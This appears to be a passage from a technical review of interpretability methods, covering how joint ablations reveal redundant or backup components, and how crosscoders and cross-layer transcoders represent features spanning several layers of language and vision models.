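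By contrast, the first MLP's interaction with each of the next three was between −0.29 and −0.39, as expected if they depend on its output. Neighbouring MLPs can thus be partly redundant with each other while all relying on the same earlier one.

### When the joint effect is smaller than the sum

The IOI circuit also contains a clear chain, from the heads that detect the repeated "John" to the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs, each combining an S-inhibition head with an earlier head that supplies it, and every pair had a negative interaction. The strongest was between head 5 in layer 5 and head 6 in layer 8. Removing them separately had effects of 1.08 and 1.21, but removing both had an effect of about 1.79, less than the sum of about 2.30, because the later head is less useful without the earlier one's information.

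For the whole circuit, the shortfall is so large that ablating only its 26 heads lowered the lead by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Ablating the smaller set lowered the lead more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

When every head's output comes from a prompt with other names, nothing at the last position can distinguish "Mary" from "John", so the lead of "Mary" should average about zero. This implies that the intact model's lead was about 3.7 and that ablating the circuit alone leaves the model favouring "John" by about 1.1.

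The 118 heads outside the circuit cause the reversal. They help while the circuit is intact, since removing them lowers the lead by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, removing them raises the lead by 1.08, so they must be shifting the output towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52. A standard faithfulness test would detect the drop of 1.44 but not this change of sign.

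#### A positive interaction without a substitute

Two parts can have a positive interaction even if they can't do the same job. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the two heads that oppose the right name had positive interactions. For example, removing the copy suppressor in layer 10 raised the lead by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 when head 6 in layer 8, an S-inhibition head, had already been removed.

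These heads push the answer in opposite directions, and their interaction of +0.63 comes from release rather than backup, even though redundancy would produce the same sign. A researcher therefore needs to know the signs of the separate effects, as well as the sign of the interaction, to interpret it.

#### "Redundancy" with the opposite sign

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, uses "redundancy" for joint effects that are smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The model, Geneformer, is a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells rather than on text. Kendiukhov found features in it with sparse autoencoders and grouped them in threes by biological process, such as cell division, with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11. He then removed the features in each group singly, in pairs and all together,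 and measured the change in features at layer 17.

The score is the joint effect divided by the sum of the single effects. It averaged about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three. Among 5,000 measured effects on later features, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 4,703 cases, about equal in 290 and larger in seven. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as more features are removed, because removing the third feature adds little damage.

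In the sense used for backup heads, this is the opposite of redundancy. The same ratio can be worked out for the small invented models:

| Model | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Split | 1 | 1 |
| Either-or | No finite value, since the single effects are 0 | No finite value |

Geneformer's ratios fall between those of the serial and split models. When Kendiukhov removed 4,065 features from layer 5 one at a time, all but eight measurably affected later features. If the features could fully replace one another, removing one should have done little.

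The word has two uses because Kendiukhov's features overlap in the damage their removal causes, while backup heads overlap in the work they can do. The sign would also reverse in an experiment that restored parts instead of removing them, because restoring both parts of the either-or model achieves no more than restoring one.

A chain of features, each feeding the next, would explain the Geneformer result at least as well as redundancy. The features in each group come from different layers, so removing the one in layer 0 may already weaken those in layers 5 and 11. Removing the later ones as well would then have less effect than removing them alone.

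Interactions between pairs of features could by themselves lower the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects by more than the measured fall, from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triples. Suppose removing any one feature has an effect of 1. A ratio of 0.74 means that removing a pair has an effect of 1.48, so the interaction is −0.52. Three features form three pairs, so if only pairs interacted, removing all three would have an effect of 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, a ratio of 0.48. The measured ratio of 0.59 is higher, so the three-way interaction is positive in this simplified case.

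### Accuracy can make shared work look like backup

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps between the effects of removing parts one at a time and removing them together. Ye trained ten small transformers to sort lists of numbers, each with a different random seed. Every model had four layers, with four heads and an MLP in each. Ye trained them on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer lists.

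Ye looked for components with large gradients that seemed unimportant when removed alone. The gradient measures how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in a component's weights. On average, removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8.

| Seed | Accuracy before removal (%) | Mean drop from one removal (points) | Drop from joint removal (points) |
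|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 78 | 9.0 | 14 |
| 123 | 78 | 4.0 | 52 |
| 456 | 65 | 9.5 | 41 |
| 789 | 64 | 1.3 | 36 |
| 1010 | 66 | 2.5 | 61 |
| 2020 | 67 | 3.6 | 53 |
| 3030 | 72 | −1.3 | 10 |
| 4040 | 73 | −0.5 | 73 |
| 5050 | 72 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 6060 | 72 | 2.7 | 72 |

Removing the parts together lowered accuracy by 10 to 73 points, and two of the models lost all their accuracy. In one of these two, removing one part at a time had slightly improved accuracy on average. The model with seed 42 showed the reverse of redundancy. Each single removal lowered its accuracy by 9 points, so even two of them would add up to 18, more than the 14 points it lost when the parts were removed together.

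Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the single removals predict. That overstates the excess, because 3.1 points is the average drop from removing one component, not the sum for all the components removed together. The paper does not say how many components each joint removal included, but Ye counted 35 attention heads of this kind across the ten models, an average of 3.5 per model. If each joint removal took out all of a model's heads of this kind and nothing else, the single drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint damage would be about four times that.

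Ye picked components whose removal did little harm relative to the size of their gradients, which also tends to lower the figure for single removals. The drops from joint removal are still real, but the average gap is weak evidence about components chosen in other ways.

Ye's explanation is that the components compensate for one another. The measurements cannot distinguish this from a simple division of labour, because Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place. Suppose each component adds a little to the model's margin for the right number. Removing one may leave the margin positive everywhere, so accuracy doesn't change, while removing four makes it negative. The split model with a cut-off at 0.5 behaves the same way. Measuring logits before and after each removal would show whether the effects on the margin simply add up.

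Ye presents the results as a failure of gradients, which overestimated the importance of these components. The joint removals suggest that the gradients were partly right and that removing components one at a time understated their importance. Most of the overlap may be within layers rather than across them, since 21 of the 35 heads were in the second layer.

#### One layer against four

The same difficulty affects an experiment across the layers of Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) moved every name to another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option that now had the right name. One fine-tuned version did so on 66.9% of 320 questions.

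Laya reads its score for each option at a marker token placed before that option. The researchers blocked attention from each marker to its option's name, so that information couldn't pass directly between them in the chosen layers. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 together reduced the rate by 50.7 points, to 16.2%. Blocking it in a single layer reduced the rate by at most 41.2 points, in layer 16. Accuracy on questions with the names in their proper places stayed at about 90% under the four-layer block.

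Khan and colleagues conclude that several layers read the name redundantly, since blocking any single layer has a smaller effect than blocking all four. But the split model also predicts this. Blocking layer 17 alone lowered the rate by at least 5 points, so the separate effects of layers 16 and 17 add up to at least 46.2 points, compared with 50.7 for all four layers blocked together. Layers 14 and 15 each had effects below 5 points, so the four single effects could easily add up to the joint effect or more.

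With wider windows, too, the combined effect was no larger than the sum of the separate effects. Blocking layers 14 to 17 lowered the rate by 50.7 points, and blocking layers 18 to 21 in a separate run lowered it by about 15.3, for a total of about 66. Blocking all 28 layers lowered it by 63.1. This is weak evidence against redundancy, because the rate started at 66.9% and so could not have fallen by much more than 66 points. The experiment does show that the name reaches the marker through more than one layer.

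Removing heads was much less effective than blocking attention. On two types of question that the researchers had not used to choose the heads, the unmodified model followed the name 75.0% of the time. Removing the 20 heads with the largest single effects reduced this to 65.0%, while blocking attention in four layers reduced it to 19.4%. Removing 80 heads reduced it to 29.4%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 41.9%.

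One reason is that removing a head stops everything it does, not just its reading of names. Another possible reason is that the ranking is based on the effect of removing each head alone, which underrates heads that can compensate for one another.

### Two routes to the same answer

Another comparison by Khan and colleagues does show strong redundancy. On ordinary questions, an option's name and its description point to the same answer. They used a version of Laya that had learned to rely on descriptions because it was trained on shuffled and meaningless names. They then removed each source of information in turn, blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 and deleting the descriptions from the input.

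| What the model could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names and descriptions | 87.5% |
| Descriptions, with names blocked | 87.0% |
| Names, with descriptions deleted | 83.0% |
| Neither | 24.8% |

Removing each source separately lowers accuracy by 0.5 and 4.5 points, while removing both lowers it by 62.7, to about the level of random guessing (roughly 25% correct). These losses closely fit the either-or model. In the version without the special training, the separate losses add up to 2.5 points and the joint loss is 24.9.

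Here the input contains the answer twice, so the model need not have developed a backup part to compensate for damage. But a researcher who blocked only the names would still conclude that the model doesn't use them.

The conflicting questions also reveal the hidden route from the names. After the special training, the model followed a misplaced name on only 11.2% of these questions, but the rate rose to 55.9% when the researchers blocked the markers from reading the descriptions in layers 14 to 17. Training had left the route from the names in place and strengthened the competing route from the descriptions.

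### Main circuits with no compact backup

Removing a main circuit can reveal a small group of heads that take over, as on the IOI task, but this does not always happen. In July 2026, researchers studying animacy circuits, which deal with the difference between living and non-living things, removed the main circuit in four models and found almost no compact backup.

This result matters because much of the evidence for compact backups comes from one task in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues, however, tested eight other models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. They removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by their method. This did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage, depending on the model, as removing the same four heads and ten random ones.

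Those ratios show that the extra heads matter once the main ones are gone, but not how much they matter while the main ones are present. They therefore can't distinguish backups from heads that always contribute alongside the main ones. Removing ten heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did even more damage in three of the eight models.

The animacy result does not rule out more widely spread compensation. Gupta and colleagues found compensation involving 34 heads in the largest Pythia model. If compensation were spread across even more heads, no small set would stand out as a backup, but the effect of removing the main circuit would still understate that circuit's role.

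## Dictionaries of features that span several layers

A researcher who removes heads or layers in groups has to guess which ones do the same job. Features can narrow the guess, because two layers that hold the same feature may overlap in their work. But a sparse autoencoder covers only one place in the model, so researchers often train one per layer to follow a feature through the network. Each autoencoder learns its own dictionary, or set of directions, so a feature present in many layers gets an entry in many dictionaries.

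*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example of a model with three features. Features 1 and 2 are present in five successive layers, and MLPs combine them into feature 3, which is present in the last three of those layers. Training a separate dictionary on each layer would list 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features. Deleting a feature from the residual stream at one layer leaves it in place at earlier layers, where other components may already have read it. Whether it returns in later layers depends on how the model produces it.

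### Carried, amplified, recomputed or split

Suppose that separate dictionaries find the same feature in the stream after layers 4, 5 and 6. At least four arrangements could produce this:

- Carried: the MLP in layer 4 writes the feature, and the stream carries it forward unchanged.
- Amplified: the MLP in layer 4 writes the feature, and each later MLP reads it and adds more of it.
- Recomputed: each of the three MLPs works out the whole feature from earlier evidence and writes its own copy.
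- Split: each MLP computes only part of the feature, and the parts identify it only when added together.

The split arrangement is called cross-layer superposition. In ordinary superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature uses several neurons and shares them with other features. In the cross-layer form, a feature's neurons are in different layers.

The table shows how much of the feature's normal strength remains after layer 6 for two ways of removing it. The figures hold if copies and parts are equal in size, each amplifying MLP doubles the feature, and nothing else responds to the removal.

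| Arrangement | Removing what layer 5's MLP writes | Deleting the feature from the stream after layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried | 100% | 0% |
| Amplified | 50% | 0% |
| Recomputed | 67% | 33% |
| Split | 67% | 33% |

Removing one MLP's write can therefore have no effect on a carried feature, even though the neighbouring MLP produced all of it. Deleting the feature from the stream works for carried and amplified features, but only from the layer where it is deleted onwards. A recomputed or split feature partly returns because layer 6 writes to the stream again.

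The recomputed and split features have the same strength after each removal, but what remains is not equally useful. Suppose a neuron in layer 4 responds to France and to cheese, a neuron in layer 5 responds to France and to wine, and each adds 1 to the same direction in the stream. A later neuron fires when the total exceeds 1.5, which happens only for France. Removing either write leaves France with a total of 1, the same as cheese or wine, so the later neuron does not fire. The interaction between the two writes is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, as in the serial model.

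Now suppose that both neurons respond to France alone and the later neuron fires at any total above 0.5. Removing either write has no effect, but removing both stops the later neuron from firing, so the interaction is +1, as in the either-or model. Single removals understate the layers' combined role when the layers recompute the feature, as they do here, and overstate it when the feature is split between them.

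Lindsey and colleagues give a reason to expect features to be split across layers. Every MLP adds to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring layers behave almost like parallel branches, except that the later one can also use the earlier one's output. If a model has more layers than a calculation has steps, it can spread one step over two layers. It is unknown how many features a network could store this way, and a 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, found no published limit for the cross-layer case.

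### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a single sparse dictionary for several layers. Let aₗ be the model's activations at layer l for one token. The encoder combines all the layers into one list of feature activations f:

f = ReLU(Σ Eₗ aₗ + b), summed over the layers l

Eₗ is the encoder matrix for layer l, b is a constant vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer then has its own decoder Dₗ and constant dₗ, which rebuild that layer's activations from the shared list:

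âₗ = Dₗ f + dₗ

A feature thus has one activation per token but a separate direction in every layer. Training minimises

Σ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ · (‖D₁,ᵢ‖ + ‖D₂,ᵢ‖ + … )

where Dₗ,ᵢ is the direction of feature i in layer l. The second sum penalises active features in proportion to the total length of their directions. If a feature has a direction of length 1 in each of four layers, its penalty is 4λfᵢ, the same as for four separate single-layer features. Merging them doesn't reduce the penalty, but it frees three places in the dictionary for other features.

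This version is called acausal because the encoder reads the same layers that the decoder rebuilds. A feature's activation may therefore depend on a layer later than the one it helps to explain, so it can't represent a step in the model's calculation. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and rebuilds that layer and all later ones. A strictly causal crosscoder predicts later activations from earlier ones. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) treats causal crosscoders as a generalisation of transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input.

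### What the first crosscoders found

Lindsey and colleagues trained acausal crosscoders on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared them with sets of 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoders had a substantially lower loss. The layers therefore share a lot of linearly correlated structure, which a crosscoder can store once.

Crosscoders need fewer features than separate autoencoders but more compute to train. Each crosscoder feature reads from and writes to 18 layers, so training a crosscoder takes as much compute as training 18 autoencoders with the same number of features each. At large budgets, crosscoders took about twice as much compute as separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

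To reach the same loss, the weakly causal version needed slightly less compute than the acausal one but three to four times as many features. When the researchers limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss improved steadily as the window widened from one layer to all 18, and the gains did not tail off.

Most features were strongest in one layer, as measured by the length of their decoder direction, and weaker before and after it. Some faded suddenly, but many faded gradually and remained substantial across most or all of the model. Their directions were much more stable between layers than expected by chance, but still drifted considerably, even where the feature stayed strong. A feature that was only carried forward would keep its direction, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does more than pass these features along.

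A further experiment suggests that the drift comes from MLPs, which seem to pass on many features along a different direction. The experiment used a crosscoder trained to read the stream before an MLP and rebuild both that stream and the MLP's output. Its features formed three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, and in both. The directions of the shared features were only weakly correlated between the two places. A researcher who deletes one fixed direction from every layer could therefore miss much of a drifting feature.

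Lindsey and colleagues warn that the gradual growth of features does not establish cross-layer superposition, because the same pattern would appear if one layer produced the whole feature and the next amplified it. They suggest tracing the circuit that produces the feature to tell the two cases apart, and they describe their results as preliminary.

### Long directions in many layers, but dependence on two

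A long decoder direction shows that a feature helps to rebuild a layer. It doesn't show that the feature's activation depends on that layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two separately for crosscoders trained on eight places in each of four language models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B. They scored how evenly a quantity is spread over the layers as

coherence = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₈) / (the largest of the eight)

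The score is 1 if one layer accounts for everything and 8 if all contribute equally. When d was the length of the decoder direction, the average score was above 7. It fell to about 2 when d was instead the change in a feature's activation caused by setting one layer's activations to zero in the crosscoder's input.

Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers. The loss adds up a separate error for each layer, so nothing in training encourages a feature to draw on more than one. Many features that depended on a single layer detected only surface patterns such as digits, while features that drew on more layers were more likely to detect concepts such as US states.

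However, a low score does not show that the model holds the feature in only two layers. If eight layers carry the same information, an encoder can read it from any one and ignore the rest. The test also altered only the crosscoder's input while the language model ran normally, so it measured what the dictionary depends on, not what the model does.

An alternative, the fmxcoder, restricts how a feature's directions can vary between layers and hides randomly chosen layers from the encoder during training. These changes roughly doubled the score for dependence and cut reconstruction error by 25 to 50%. A feature can keep its activation when a layer is hidden only if other layers hold related information, so the improvement is evidence of overlap between layers. But hiding layers also favors dictionaries that use every available copy of the information, including copies the language model may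 never use.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a causal design to study how features produce one another. In their cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, each feature reads the stream at one layer and helps to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the stream at layer l, the activations of the features that read there are

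zₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. The predicted output of the MLP in layer l is

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖ→ₗ zₖ, summed over layers k from 1 to l

where Dₖ→ₗ is the decoder from features in layer k to the MLP output in layer l. Training minimises

Σ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · zᵢ)

Here yₗ is the MLP's real output, Dᵢ is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, no active feature can have a penalty above λ.

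A CLT reconstructs MLP outputs, while a crosscoder trained on the residual stream reconstructs the stream itself, so they treat carried features differently. If an MLP writes a feature once and later MLPs do nothing with it, the CLT feature needs a decoder only for the layer where it was written. A crosscoder would give the same feature a direction in every layer that carries it. Large CLT decoder vectors for later layers therefore suggest that the feature isn't just being carried and that later MLPs add something predictable from it. Those MLPs could be amplifying the feature, recomputing it, contributing part of it or opposing it.

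The number of decoders grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, and a 36-layer model needs 666. Training therefore takes a lot of compute, but it is no longer limited to large laboratories. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features for each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs.

#### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then built a replacement model that uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP output and runs attention as usual. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%, which excluded the easiest predictions.

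This dictionary had an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Such errors can build up because each layer of the replacement model receives the imperfect output of the layers before it.

To study a single prompt more exactly, Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model. They added back the CLT's error at each layer and token, and fixed the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. This model reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt, but it may do so by different steps, so they also compared how the two models respond to small changes. One layer after a change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers.

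### How repeated features become one node

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the local replacement model reaches its answer on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the CLT's errors and the possible output tokens. An edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another. For features s and t, in layers p and q, it is

edge = zₛ · Σ (dₛ→ₗ · Jₗ→q · eₜ), summed over layers l from p to q − 1

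The number zₛ is the activation of s, dₛ→ₗ is the vector that s writes at layer l, and eₜ is the direction that t reads. J describes how the stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from layer l to layer q.

The sum over layers merges repeated features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Copenhagen" feature in layer 1 has an activation of 2 and writes to the MLP outputs of layers 1, 2 and 3. Per unit of activation, these writes raise a "Denmark" feature in layer 4 by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The graph shows one Copenhagen node, with an edge to Denmark of 2 × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 1.8. If the transcoders were trained separately for each layer, the graph would show up to three Copenhagen nodes, with edges to each other and to Denmark.

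Ameisen and colleagues found a longer chain on a real prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". Per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT merged them into features in layer 1. In their example graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. In a pair of graphs for a different prompt, the share of influence that reached the output from the input tokens without passing through an error node was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

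One suggested reason for such chains is that, in many models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Normalisation divides by this norm, so a vector written early shrinks unless later layers keep adding to it. Later layers that repeat a feature for this reason are amplifying it, not storing spare copies. If the later features depend on the first, removing the first removes the whole chain.

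*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) argues that merging helps researchers distinguish new features from those carried forward from earlier layers. Merging makes the graph easier to read, but it can hide how the later writes arise. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. The CLT graph omitted this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues say the graph would be unfaithful to the original model if the exchange also happens there.

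A single node in layer 1 can mislead someone choosing what to remove by making it look as though removing that feature would also stop everything it writes in later layers. This is true in the replacement model, where the CLT calculates every later write from the activation in layer 1. In the original model, a later MLP may compute the same content from other information and continue to write it.

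### Whether the spread comes from the model or the training

A CLT's penalty favours merging features even if the model does not compute them together. For example, if four features each have a decoder vector of length 1 in a different layer, and c times the activation is 1, their total penalty is 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05, in units of λ. If they are merged into one feature, the joined decoder has length 2 and the penalty is only tanh(2) = 0.96. Merging did not reduce the crosscoder's penalty in this way, so a wide decoder in a CLT is weaker evidence that the model computes the features together than it would be in a crosscoder of the same kind.

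Directly limiting the number of active features creates a similar incentive. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base and allowed 360 active features per token. One version assigned ten to each layer. The other selected the 360 from all layers together, ranking features by the total size of what each would write to its own and later layers.

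With the shared budget, most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 active features, and the last layer received 0.9 on average. The middle layers were also the hardest to reconstruct under the equal budget, but difficulty explained only part of the pattern. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last layers received few although some were not easy. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both exceptions to the fact that early features can write to all later layers using little extra budget.

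Sharing the budget slightly improved the average reconstruction: unexplained variance fell from 27.64% to 27.07%. The share of influence that avoided error nodes rose from 0.577 to 0.617. However, reconstruction got worse in each of the last nine layers. The small number of features in those layers shows that earlier features can predict much of what the MLPs there write, but not that the model could do without those MLPs.

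#### How much open CLTs write to later layers

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the spread in two openly available CLTs, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. For a feature that reads at layer l, they calculated

ratio = Σ ‖Dₗ→ₖ‖² for k > l, divided by Σ ‖Dₗ→ₖ‖² for k ≥ l

where each D is the feature's own decoder vector. The ratio is 0 if the feature writes only to its own layer and approaches 1 if it writes almost entirely to later ones. Most features scored above 0.8. For comparison, a feature that wrote equally to every available layer would score 0.96 in the first layer of Gemma's 26 and 0.75 in the fourth-last layer of either model.

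The exception was a group of late-layer features that scored around 0.5 and closely matched single neurons in the original MLP. In every layer Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, features that matched a neuron less closely wrote more to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

They take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections do not reflect the original model's computation, based partly on tests of ordinary single-layer transcoders. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The match was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The neuron-like features alone scored the same, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05.

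Cross-layer superposition could also explain the negative correlation in the CLTs. If the model really does split a feature across neurons in several layers, that feature would match no single neuron well and would also write to later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not measure how the CLT features without a matching neuron respond to changes, and they leave open whether those features are faithful.

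#### Vision models

Cross-layer decoders do not always make a better replacement. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained both kinds of transcoder on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When they replaced every MLP for every token, accuracy on three sets of images fell by slightly more with the CLT than with per-layer transcoders:

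| Images | Original model | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 39.54% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

CLIP splits an image into patches, represents each patch as a token, and adds a classification token that gathers information about the whole image. With either method, replacing the MLPs only for the classification token kept accuracy within half a point of the original.

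Chatzoudis and colleagues also calculated how much each layer's features contributed to each reconstructed MLP output. Most of the contribution came from the same layer for patch tokens, but from many layers for the classification token, where some early layers contributed at least as much as the layer being reconstructed.

They tested these contributions by removing terms from the reconstruction of the last MLP's output. On ImageNet-100, removing the largest layer contribution lowered accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the four largest of the 12 gave 80.56%. On COCO, removing the largest lowered accuracy by only 0.28 points. The earlier MLPs ran normally throughout, so these results show which CLT features are needed to imitate the last MLP but do not measure what CLIP would lose without an earlier layer.

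### What correlation across layers can show

Crosscoders and CLTs learn from activations recorded while the model runs normally. They group activity in different layers when the same feature activation can predict it. This correlation is evidence that those layers contain related information, but many causal arrangements can produce it.

Suppose a feature appears in the outputs of the MLPs in layers 4 and 9 on exactly the same tokens. Layer 9 might read the feature from layer 4's output, or both layers might compute it independently from the input. The recorded activations could be identical in both cases. A dictionary trained on them would then be identical too, and improving its reconstruction could not distinguish the cases. Removing the feature from layer 4's output could distinguish them, because the feature would disappear from layer 9's output in the first case and stay the same in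 the second.

If layer 9 still writes the feature after that removal, it may always have computed it independently, or it may have started to do so in response to the removal. Comparing the layer's inputs before and after could help to separate these explanations. The presence of a feature in both layers also does not show that later components use it. To test that, a researcher has to remove each write alone and then both together, and measure the effect on later components or on the output.

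Dictionaries are still useful for choosing which parts to test together. If a feature has long decoder vectors in five layers, for example, researchers can try removing its writes to those layers together. This grouping can be wrong, since the dictionary may merge unrelated computations or split a single one.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the links in their graphs by removing every active feature on 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is good evidence that the graphs contain causal information, although the researchers kept attention patterns fixed. They note that their method nearly guarantees agreement for direct links, so indirect effects, which pass through other features, are the stronger test.

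The graphs are least informative about dormant backups, because they normally include only features that are active on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would activate. If the researcher keeps attention patterns fixed during the search, it could still miss backup heads like those on the IOI task, because they take over by attending more to the right name.

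## Tests on models whose inner workings are known

In a real language model, nobody can check whether a joint ablation or a cross-layer feature has captured all of a mechanism, because nobody knows the whole mechanism. The search for backups of animacy circuits in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem. The researchers removed the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 for faithfulness, then ran the same gradient-based search on the remaining connections and found almost nothing. Either the models had no compact backup or the search could not detect one. For example, two backups that could each replace the main circuit might each keep the search from detecting the other, as in the three-way either-or model.

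Running the search on a model with a known backup would show whether the search can find one. Researchers build small models whose mechanisms they choose for tests of this kind.

### Compiled programs rarely contain redundancy

Many of these test models start as short programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into transformer weights, so researchers know what every component does. For InterpBench, a widely used benchmark, researchers then train a new transformer to keep the program's computation and circuit but have weights more like those of an ordinary model, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes.

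Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT, the gap between a component's noising and denoising effects, in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

This is because Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. INT can differ from zero only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the two prompts, for example when it compares two counts.

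A benchmark made of such programs hardly tests whether a method can cope with redundancy. In the either-or model, noising a component has no effect and denoising it has the full effect. In programs where noising and denoising always agree, a search that uses only noising can score perfectly without having to find a backup. The 30 programs with some interaction may not test for redundancy either, because interaction can also arise when an operation needs both of its inputs, as when it compares two counts. These measurements cover only the compiled programs, and the transformers that InterpBench trains from them may behave differently.

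Known circuits can expose faults in the scores researchers use. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made rival circuits of the same size by swapping some of the connections in the known circuits of ten InterpBench models. They then compared each circuit's faithfulness score with how often it gave the intact model's answer on new prompts. The known circuits gave the same answer as the intact model 97.3% to 100% of the time.

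When Geng and colleagues replaced the signals from outside the circuit with zeros, the faithfulness score for one model was higher for the worse circuit in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and a rival. On average, the circuits that wrongly scored higher matched 61 percentage points fewer answers. When they used signals from other prompts instead of zeros, the error rate was at most 9.3% in any of the ten models. That comparison is somewhat biased towards the second method, because they also used signals from other prompts when they counted matching answers. Still, a benchmark that ranks circuits by faithfulness can rank a wrong circuit above the right one, so it is safer to compare a circuit's connections directly with the known ones.

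### Models with redundancy built in

Chen and colleagues did plant redundancy on purpose. They built a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each output 1, and passed the sum x of the two through

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The result is 1 when x is 1 or 2, and 0 when x is 0, so either head alone is enough. They then ran three circuit searches on it. ACDC removes connections one after another, EdgePruning learns which connections to keep, and EAP estimates each connection's effect from a gradient.

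Under noising, ACDC and EdgePruning each found only one of the two heads. The search order determined which head ACDC found, and the starting values determined which head EdgePruning found. EAP found neither, because the curve's gradient is zero at x = 2. Under denoising, which starts from x = 0, all three methods found both heads.

This confirms what the theory of OR gates predicts, but the case is easy because both heads are in the same layer and fully active, and the model has almost no other parts to complicate the search. A backup that stays inactive in a later layer would be a harder test.

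Other test models spread work over several layers without duplicating it. One in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) has 100 inputs and must compute x + ReLU(x) for each. It has only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs, so it computes each function with several neurons in both layers. Any correct account of how the model computes one function must therefore include parts of both MLPs.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports recovering the known mechanisms of this model, and of a similar one with three MLPs, with only a small error. The method splits the weight matrices into simple pieces, then learns which pieces it can weaken by random amounts, all at once, without changing the output on a given input. A penalty keeps the number of important pieces low.

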